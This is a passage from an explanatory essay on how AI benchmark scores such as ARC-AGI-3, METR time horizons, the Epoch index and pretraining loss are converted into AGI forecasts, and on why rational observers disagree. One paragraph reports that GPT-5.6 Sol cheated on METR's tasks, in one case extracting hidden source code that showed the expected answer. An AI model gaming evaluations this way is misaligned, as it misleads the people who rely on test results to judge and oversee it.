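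OpenAI gains from the higher score, but the argument is good, and François Chollet of ARC Prize largely accepted it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but considered general settings acceptable if they are available to all users. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but said he could accept this if ARC Prize reported the settings and the costs. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result.

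ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models when they all get the same minimal interface and have to decide for themselves what to write down. It still thinks a future AGI should be able to beat the games under these conditions. It uses the adapter to see how well a model does with the memory its maker designed for it.

There is good reason to prefer the adapter score when comparing Astra with people, because the human players remembered what they had been thinking. Neither harness is neutral for comparing models with one another. A model trained to rely on private reasoning loses more under the standard harness than one that writes everything in its notes, while adapters introduce differences between the companies' software. The standard harness also has the advantage that ARC Prize can read the notes a model carries from move to move, whereas it can't read the private reasoning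 that OpenAI's adapter preserves.

### Comparing unlike scores

Before Astra, ARC Prize's official scores all came from the standard harness.

| Released | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| Spring 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40% | |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
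| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

OpenAI's launch post listed Astra's 99.9% in the same row as Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2%. A footnote explained that Astra had used OpenAI's own harness with two settings changed. The Next Web admitted that its launch coverage had compared 99.9% with 7.8% without a caveat. Astra scored eight times as high as Sol on the standard harness, but nearly 13 times as high in the launch post's mixed comparison.

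A Chinese report published the next morning, Huxiu's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Astra，称其具备AGI级能力并开启新时代* (2026), made the leap look even larger. It put 99.9% beside 0.51% from half a year earlier and a human average of 48%, although the three numbers came from two harnesses and two sets of games. Some coverage was more careful. The full headline of Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (2026) also mentioned the far higher score with the adapter.

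Even under the harsher conditions, which give the right comparison, scores rose from less than 1% to 62.7% in about six months. But the harness also affects how we should read the early scores. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 recorded games by two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. They found that the models noticed what a key did without grasping the rule behind it, mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout, and won levels without learning anything they could use on the next. ARC Prize treated all of these failures as limits of the models.

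Some of it may have been a limit of the test, at least for GPT-5.5. A model that loses its reasoning after every move will struggle to carry a lesson from one level to the next. The harness is a less likely explanation for a model mistaking a game for Breakout. The Next Web also reports that Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on the leaderboard, cleared every level with a harness Nvidia built. If so, models could do more in the spring and summer than their scores suggested, and part of the apparent leap in September came from better ways of running them.

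Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave the top score as 98.6%, while the published post gave 99.99%. OpenAI said that such adjustments were normal. Most likely, 98.6% is ARC Prize's result at maximum effort and 99.99% its result at high effort, since the published post gives each model's best score at any setting. The change makes no practical difference here, because all six adapter runs scored above 96%.

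### Whether a test measures what its name promises

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that cannot be observed directly, such as personality, and general intelligence raises the same problem. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

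| What the benchmark's creators did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used margins of error or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Took all their tasks from data that was already to hand | 12.3% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Less than 10% |

Nearly half of the benchmarks that defined their subject used a contested definition. Bean and colleagues found at least one weakness in almost every benchmark. Their ratings are inexact, since pairs of reviewers who rated the same papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The study also left out tests that companies publish without peer review. Still, a typical benchmark score comes with no margin of error and no human score for comparison.

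ARC-AGI-3 came out too late to be included in the review. It would have done better than most benchmarks because it has a stated definition of intelligence, a carefully collected human baseline and an explicit argument for its tasks, though it lacks the statistics. It is harder to tell whether success at its games shows the ability to learn anything a human can learn.

#### The choice of tasks

The tasks in a benchmark limit what its score can show. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them won't predict how well it copes with awkward numbers.

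ARC-AGI-3 is also limited because its games have fixed rules and goals and test a deliberately unrepresentative part of human ability. ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so AI will always do badly on a new ARC test at first. This makes the tests useful for finding weaknesses, but a score below 1% at launch is little evidence of how far AI is from human ability in general, and a score near 100% mainly shows that AI has overcome the weakness the test targeted.

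In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was delighted that Astra wrote down the games' rules in a shorthand it had invented, because he had argued for years that AI needs explicit, symbolic models of the world. But he called the robustness of that ability "THE key question" and expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. The benchmark has no open-ended tasks, so it can't settle that question.

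#### Contamination

A model may do well on a test because it was exposed to it in training, most simply by learning the answers from its training data. Bean and colleagues cite GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Models scored significantly lower when tested on new questions of the same kind written by researchers.

Private questions prevent memorising but not every kind of preparation. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the two earlier ARC tests, which consist of coloured grids given to models as numbers. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, though nobody had mentioned ARC or any colours to it. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training. Chollet and colleagues couldn't tell whether the exposure was deliberate or how much it had helped.

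The ARC-AGI-3 technical report describes how a company could train for the benchmark without seeing any private questions. It could have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results, millions of times over. Little in the private puzzles would then be new to a model trained this way.

ARC Prize tried to guard against this in the new benchmark by keeping 110 of the 135 games private and giving them different mechanics from the public ones. It bars companies from retaining the semi-private games, but admits that some leakage is still possible. Nobody has produced evidence that contamination helped Astra. OpenAI says that its two harness settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but that statement covers only the software and doesn't show whether Astra trained on similar games.

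OpenAI did test for contamination on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%. Because the models might have read about those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version from flaws discovered between June and August 2026, on which Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. The newer flaws may be harder, so the drop doesn't prove that the models had seen the old ones. But the second version gives a better idea of how Astra would do with a fresh flaw, and it shows a wider gap between the two models.

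#### Saturation and replacement

Once the best models score close to 100%, a test can no longer show which of them is better or whether they are still improving. The first ARC test lasted about five years. ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00% on 17 November, with Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The page doesn't name the harness and lists GPT-6's 99.95% and GPT-5.6's 7.78% in the same column, so it still mixes scores that aren't directly comparable.

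The third ARC test still separates weaker models from the leaders. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on the first ARC test and 81.7% on the second, but 2.55% on the third. Someone who looked only at the older tests would have put it close to the leaders.

ARC Prize releases a new version roughly every year, partly because private questions gradually leak and partly because it wants to measure the remaining gap. For the next version, it is considering how to test open-ended innovation and whether AI can improve itself. New versions help the foundation direct research, but they make it hard to track the distance to AGI over time because scores start again near zero with each one. Chollet's own criterion avoids this problem. He wrote in 2024 that AGI will be here when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. By that standard, Astra's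 99.9% matters less than how hard it turns out to be to design the next test.

### Which system the score describes

Benchmarks often test a model together with other software. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a setup called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find paths, handle combat and predict patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened. ARC Prize describes such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had no such help. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists systems that other people have assembled, and most of its scores are self-reported.

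The line between a model and the software around it also moves. Writing out reasoning step by step began as a technique that outsiders used with GPT-3, and OpenAI later trained o1 to do it. ARC Prize expects the best general ideas from harnesses to be built into models too. The Next Web objected that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while the product on sale is a model. But developers who buy access to Astra can use the same features, so the score fairly describes what they can get. It is less clear that it describes what ChatGPT users get, because OpenAI notes that it ran its tests in its research environment or through its developer interface, which can give slightly different output from ChatGPT.

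Sometimes a benchmark score comes from a version of a model that the company hasn't released. In 2025, critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal version, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the company had fudged the results.

The Navier–Stokes proof raises the same issue without any suggestion of cheating. A stronger internal OpenAI model found the proof, and Astra only formalised and verified it. An estimate of how close Astra is to general intelligence should count only Astra's part, while an estimate for OpenAI should count the proof too. Outsiders can't run the internal model, though, so they know about one spectacular success but not how often the model fails or what else it can do.

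## How test results are turned into estimates of distance

Measuring how close a model is to general intelligence requires a scale that includes both. Benchmark percentages don't provide one, because 60% on two different tests can represent very different abilities. Researchers estimating distance mostly use the length of the tasks a model can complete, an index that combines many benchmarks, or how well a model predicts text. They still have to decide where general intelligence lies on the scale and estimate how fast models will keep moving towards it.

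### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. The best-known estimates come from METR, the organisation that evaluates AI models, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate. The model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

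success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon at any other success rate p follows from the same curve:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon equals the 50% horizon multiplied by (1/4)^(1/β), where β is the slope of the fitted curve. It is half the 50% horizon if β is 2 and a quarter if β is 1. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, or about a tenth as long, which implies a β of about 0.6. The same curve would give a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because measuring one would require many more very short tasks.

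The curve is shallow because length is only one of the things that make a task hard for a model. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that were 90 minutes to three hours long, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Models also sometimes fail very easy tasks, and those failures flatten the whole curve. METR (2026) recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the model's record, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

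People with opposite views cite METR's chart of these horizons. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) compares it to a Rorschach test in which enthusiasts see AGI coming soon, people worried about safety see catastrophe, and chief executives see a reason to change strategy. Some of this is misreading. A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works alone for 12 hours, since models usually finish much faster than people, or that it can do what an employee does in 12 hours. METR's tasks are self-contained, software can check the answers, and the people who timed them were new to the work, as a freelancer would be. Someone who already knew the project might need far less time.

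Astra's horizon is longer than Huxiu's article suggests. The article's 50% and 80% horizons, 12 hours and 70 minutes, match METR's results for Opus 4.6, so Huxiu seems to have given Astra an older model's numbers. METR published newer results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), they show that Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If Astra's success rate falls as gradually with task length as Opus 4.6's, its 80% horizon is about four hours. A critic who says that nobody could trust Astra with more than an hour's work is therefore probably describing an earlier model.

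All these figures have wide margins of error. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's suite had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR (2026) acknowledged in January that few of them were still too hard for the latest models. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR says estimates above 16 hours on that suite are unreliable. The November suite includes much longer tasks, but most of its human completion times are estimates, and METR's earlier analysis suggested that one in five such estimates is off by more than a factor of four.

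Cheating adds to the uncertainty of these estimates. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. Sol's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating.

### From a horizon to a date

Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 through 2025, but METR's November results put the recent doubling time at 3.6 months. Suppose a forecaster counts a model as AGI when it can do tasks that take a person a working month (160 hours). When Astra came out in September 2026, its time horizon was 40 hours at a 50% success rate and four hours at 80%. The forecast date therefore depends on which doubling time and which success rate the forecaster uses.

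| Success rate required | Starting horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | April 2027 | November 2027 |
| 80% | 4 hours | April 2028 | October 2029 |

Two people who accept every measurement can thus reach estimates two and a half years apart. Raising the threshold from a working month to a working year adds another 13 months on the fast trend and about two years on the slow one.

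The slow trend has predicted recent results poorly. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, leaned towards it and guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. She withdrew that forecast within two months, after Opus 4.6 came out, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The post *METR Time Horizons* extends the fast trend and projects a horizon of about six months by early 2028.

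METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimate of any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check could not test whether METR's strongest testers had done the hardest tasks, which would also distort the trend.

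Extending the trend also assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the last. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models, using whatever curve best fitted the relation between the time a task takes humans and its difficulty for AI. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If horizons kept doubling at the same pace or faster through the harder stretch, the underlying ability must have grown faster than the chart suggests. But a forecast to 2028 depends on how difficulty rises for tasks that take months, which nobody has measured.

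### One number for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one number per model. It borrows a method from educational testing and assumes that a model's score depends on its capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The constant α is larger for benchmarks that separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. Software finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. Unlike a plain average, this method accounts for differences in difficulty between benchmarks, and a model doesn't need a score on every benchmark to get a value.

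The formula assumes that a single number describes each model well enough. A model that is unusually good at mathematics gets a higher C if the collection has more mathematics benchmarks. The scale also has no mark for human ability, and the size of a point depends on the formula, so an index value doesn't show what fraction of the way to AGI a model has come.

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scores 166 on Epoch's index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and Sol at 162. Astra scores a record 170 on mathematics alone but trails Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167. On Artificial Analysis's index, which uses a different selection of tests, Fable 5.1 led Astra by about five points. Two respectable indices therefore support opposite conclusions about which of these models is closer to general intelligence.

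There is some evidence for a general factor, meaning one underlying ability that raises all scores together. Astra beat Sol on every capability benchmark for which OpenAI listed both models at launch, from chemistry to spotting buttons on a screen. OpenAI chose the list, but it is long. But newer models are usually trained longer and with more computing power, which would raise most scores even if the abilities were largely unrelated. Comparing models of similar age removes some of that effect, and among those the top model varies by subject.

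The gains were also very uneven. The table gives each model's score and how much the ratio of marks won to marks lost rose from Sol to Astra. Epoch's formula measures improvement by the logarithm of this ratio.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Rise in marks won per mark lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% | 8.3 times |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% | 6.3 times |
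| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 41.4% | 3.2 times |
| Agents' Last Exam | 53.6% | 59.3% | 1.3 times |
| LifeSciBench | 59.9% | 60.3% | 1.02 times |

The 97.6% on very hard mathematics is much higher than the 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, and the 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which OpenAI groups with its computer-use tests. These differences prove little on their own because nobody matched the tests for difficulty. The changes over time are more informative. In about two months, scores on mathematics and professional work improved a great deal, while the score on Agents' Last Exam hardly improved. A single capability number fits this pattern only if some benchmarks have a very low α, which means they barely measure capability.

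### Whether the weak areas will catch up

A jagged profile is a pattern of abilities far above human level in some tasks and far below it in others. Some observers expect the weak abilities to improve as the strong ones did, with AutomationBench scores rising as mathematics scores did, only later. On this view, the distance to AGI is the time the slowest important ability will take to reach human level.

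Others think the gap is structural, because of how companies train these models. Reinforcement learning works best where software can check the result, as with a program or a proof. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for years whether the choice was good. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability.

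METR's November update tested open-ended work directly by asking models to design new evaluations of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet the best recent model at designing evaluations, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, reached "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Observers who think models are catching up can cite this improvement, while those who see a structural gap can cite the lack of a single useful design. There are too few tasks of this kind to establish a trend, and METR's Matt Putz expects establishing one to remain difficult.

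Data from real work also shows a gap with test results. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how its agents perform on the company's internal work. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models. The 46% result puts the 50% horizon for OpenAI's real research tasks somewhere around two to four hours, compared with a working week on METR's suite.

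Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even bigger difference at an 80% success rate. Horizons on real work are about nine minutes at Google and slightly longer at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart and Epoch's index are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

Some of this gap comes from differences in measurement. METR times people who are new to a task, so work that takes an OpenAI researcher 20 minutes might count as several hours on METR's scale. Companies also don't check beforehand that the tasks they give agents are possible or clearly described. The long horizons in Naam's comparison are extrapolations, so they could contain some of the error.

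How much the gap matters depends on whether it is growing. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work are doubling as fast as METR's, they are 18 months behind the benchmarks at the recent pace, or about three years behind at the old one. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If so, forecasters can't simply add a constant delay to METR's trend. One possible reply is that employees hand over harder work as agents improve, which would hold the measured horizon down. An earlier OpenAI post in the same series, published in September and also called *Research acceleration* (2026), reported that agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often.

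### More code, slightly more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in a study MIT Sloan described in September, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

Arithmetic can reconcile the first two numbers. Suppose coding is 36% of the work behind a release and everything else takes as long as before. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast, the total work falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77% of what it was, so a team can release 30% more. A very large gain in one ability would then produce a modest gain in output, even if AI had no weakness in coding.

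The other 64% is harder to explain. If it consists of meetings, approvals and waiting for customers, the study is evidence about organisations, and output will rise as they reorganise. If people have to review the code carefully because agents make mistakes, or decide which features are worth building because agents choose badly, then agents' limited ability is part of the bottleneck. Extra code that nobody wants would also explain why downloads lagged. The totals are consistent with all of these explanations, so they don't contradict the view that AI can already do most of a programmer's job, but they are evidence against using lines of code to measure how much of the job AI has taken over.

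OpenAI made a similar distinction in its September post, saying that its overall research progress would probably not keep up with its gains in code and experiments. Its staff still set priorities and judged which results to pursue.

### Whether progress is speeding up

A forecast also has to assume how fast models will improve. In November, OpenAI published how well 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, predict a fixed sample of the company's code after pretraining. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The measure is the loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 in natural logarithms. Its perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, would be 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely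 tokens.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity used to fall by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14%. Researchers would normally expect the decline to slow, since each further cut in loss tends to need more computing than the last.

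Nobody knows which loss would correspond to AGI, so any estimate of distance from these data has to assume one. If AGI required a further fall of 0.3, reaching it would take nearly 14 years at the old rate and less than two at the new rate. If the fast period lasted only one year and the old rate then returned, it would take seven and a half years.

There is a reasonable case that the fast period won't last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that Greg Brockman described the model it finished around March as two years of research producing results at once. The steep line could then reflect delayed gains arriving together. AGI would still be nearer than the old line implied, by the size of those gains.

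Loss also doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, where models learn much of what makes them useful as agents. Kaplan (2026) noted this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's own loss curve in December and called loss an excellent research tool. Capability indices do reflect that stage, and they have not shown the same sudden break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer output, so a model that predicts text better needn't be proportionally better at a long task.

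*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as finding that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, on an internal version of Epoch's index. METR thinks AI doing AI research is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued. Its assessment drew on confidential data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

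Cotra then works out how much faster the researchers must be working. Progress comes from more computing and better methods, so if computing grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain requires four to nine times the labour. She raises this to about ten times because the easiest ideas have run out, which is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff estimate for themselves. She argues that if such gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

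The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI's rate of progress on Epoch's index also roughly doubled, in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and agents were too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's rate doubled in late 2025, and the change looks much the same. Each company may have sped up once, when it scaled up reinforcement learning, and then progressed at a steady rate. If so, Anthropic's progress should stay steady through 2027 rather than keep accelerating, as it should on Cotra's account.

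## Why shared evidence can leave observers apart

Ajeya Cotra and nostalgebraist looked at the same speed-up in Anthropic's models but expected different things from 2027. They explained the speed-up differently, and the record so far fits both explanations. Elementary probability theory shows how such disagreements can persist even when everyone reasons well.

### Different starting points

A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes's rule combines the two, and it is simplest in odds, where a probability of 80% becomes 4 to 1:

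odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

Suppose two observers agree on a definition of AGI and that Astra's results are four times as likely if Astra meets the definition as if it doesn't. One starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and ends at 4 to 1, which is 80%. The other starts at 5%, or 1 to 19, and ends at 4 to 19, which is about 17%. Neither has made a mistake, but one now thinks AGI has probably arrived and the other thinks it probably hasn't. The gap between them has grown from 45 to 63 percentage points.

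More evidence of the same strength would bring them together.

| Results seen | Observer who starts at 50% | Observer who starts at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 17% |
| 2 | 94% | 46% |
| 3 | 98% | 77% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 93% |

Shared evidence brings observers with different priors closer together only if each result adds something new. Ten benchmark scores that all rose because of one improvement in training are much weaker evidence than ten independent results. Different priors alone therefore explain disagreement while the evidence is scarce or repetitive, but they can't easily explain why it would persist through years of varied evidence.

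### Doubts about the test

Doubts about a test can last much longer. Suppose two observers both start at 30%. They agree that if a test is sound, a general system gets a high score with probability 0.9 and any other system with probability 0.1. They also agree that if the test is unsound, perhaps because the developer trained the system on similar tasks, the probability of a high score is 0.9 either way. They disagree only about s, the probability that the test is sound:

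P(high score if not general) = 0.1 × s + 0.9 × (1 − s)

An observer who sets s at 90% gets a probability of 0.18 that a system that isn't general would score high. A high score is then five times as probable from a general system, so it raises her estimate that the system is general from 30% to about 68%. An observer who sets s at 20% gets 0.74, so a high score is only about 1.2 times as probable from a general system and raises his estimate from 30% to about 34%.

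The high score also lowers both observers' trust in the test, because such a score was more likely from an unsound test than from a sound one. Her confidence that the test is sound falls from 90% to 77%, and his falls from 20% to 9%. His increased doubt follows from the probabilities he started with, though to an enthusiast it looks like an excuse invented after the event.

Repeating the test doesn't help much. If the system kept scoring highly, her confidence would level off at about 81% and his would never rise above 35%, because an unsound test would also produce those scores. Only evidence about the test itself can bring their estimates together, such as OpenAI's second version of ExploitBench, which used flaws too recent to be in the models' training data.

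People also have to decide whether to believe results that others report. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) gives a formula for this:

new probability = P(claim if the result is real) × trust + P(claim if it isn't) × (1 − trust)

On a test that everyone knows to be sound, a real high score would raise an observer's confidence that general intelligence is close from 30% to 79%, and the lack of one would lower it to about 5%. If she is 90% sure that a reported high score is accurate, her confidence rises to 72%. If she is only 34% sure, which is the chance she gave a high score before any report, her confidence stays at 30%.

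*Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) models scientists who trust a colleague's data less the further the colleague's beliefs are from their own. In one version, they ignore the data once the distance passes a threshold. The scientists are trying to judge responsibly how reliable their colleagues' evidence is, but two camps further apart than that threshold can't learn from each other's results, however good the results are. An enthusiast who skips anything by Gary Marcus and a sceptic who skips anything by OpenAI are in the same position.

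### Moving in opposite directions

In these examples, both observers changed their views in the same direction, or one of them didn't change. But in a 1979 experiment, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper found people's views moving in opposite directions. They gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two fictional studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't. Both groups became surer of what they already believed. Psychologists call this belief polarisation, and many have treated it as plainly irrational.

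Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when the same evidence can rationally move people's beliefs in opposite directions. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is ahead. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the stronger player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black, so he concludes that Jones is stronger. The likelihood ratio for Smith being the stronger player is above 1 for Alice and below 1 for Bob.

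If the evidence depends only on whether the claim is true, and two people agree on how it depends on that, the evidence can't move their beliefs in opposite directions. It can do so only if another factor also affects the evidence, or affects both the evidence and the claim, and the two people have different beliefs about that factor. In the chess game, the factor is which player has the white pieces.

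Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, which discarded its private reasoning, and 99.9% with OpenAI's adapter. These scores could divide people in this way if they disagree about whether the standard harness is a fair test. The table gives invented probabilities of a gap this large.

| | System is general | System isn't general |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harness is a fair test | 10% | 40% |
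| Standard harness would cripple any player | 80% | 30% |

If the standard harness is fair, a general system should do well with either harness, so a large gap between the two scores counts against generality. If the standard harness would cripple any player, a general system should improve sharply once it gets its memory back, so the same gap counts in favour of generality. Two observers who accept every number in the table can therefore move further apart. One who starts at 60% on generality and is 80% sure that the harness is crippling rises to 76%, while one who starts at 40% and sees only a 20% chance that it is crippling falls to 30%.

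Jern and colleagues explain the death-penalty result similarly. Suppose Alice is 80% sure that the penalty deters crime but thinks most experts probably disagree with her, and that experts who are wrong produce unreliable studies. When she reads two conflicting studies, she has reason to blame the unwelcome one on the researchers' bias. With the probabilities in their model, her confidence rises to about 88%. Bob, who holds the opposite beliefs, goes from 20% sure that the penalty deters crime to about 12%. Jern and colleagues don't claim that the participants in 1979 reasoned like this, only that the results can't rule it out.

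They also ran an experiment in which 417 people diagnosed a fictional patient from two contradictory tests. By Bayes's rule, one group should have become surer of its first diagnosis. Among people reminded that the tests couldn't both be accurate, 43% of that group became surer, compared with 22% of a control group. Without the reminder, the group's most common response was to become less sure. People therefore moved in the rational direction more often than chance would explain, but many didn't.

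Standard Bayesian assumptions limit this kind of polarisation. Dorst's *Rational Polarization* points out that, under these assumptions, a person's current opinion must equal her best estimate of her future rational opinion. (Dorst rejects the assumptions and argues that predictable polarisation can be rational.) The observer who doubted the test follows this rule. A high score, which he thought quite likely, would raise his probability from 30% to 34%, and a low score would lower it to 14%. Weighted by their chances, the two outcomes average 30%. A sceptic breaks the rule if she knows that the next model release will make her more sceptical whatever happens. So does an enthusiast who reads every success as progress and every failure as a problem that the next version will fix.

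Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, shows that public information can persistently push rational people apart on several issues at once. Evidence that the issues are linked can do this. Suppose one observer gives a 70% chance to each of two claims, that current methods can produce AGI and that benchmark skills carry over to real work, while another gives each claim 30%. Both treat the claims as independent. If they then learn that the claims are either both true or both false, the first observer rises to 84% on each and the second falls to 16%.

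### Looking harder at unwelcome evidence

All these calculations treat the evidence as fixed. In practice, people decide how closely to examine each piece, and the philosopher Thomas Kelly argues in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* that this is a large part of why their views diverge. They usually study unwelcome findings more carefully than welcome ones, rather than ignoring them, and so find more of the flaws that are really there.

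Kelly contrasts this with a kind of dogmatism described by the philosopher Saul Kripke. A dogmatist reasons that because her belief is true, any evidence against it must be misleading and she can dismiss it unread. Kelly rejects this reasoning because the dogmatist's final view would depend on the order in which she came across the evidence. Someone who scrutinises an unwelcome argument and finds a real mistake in it is in a much better position. Her prior belief explains why she looked, but her reason for rejecting the argument is the mistake, which anybody can check.

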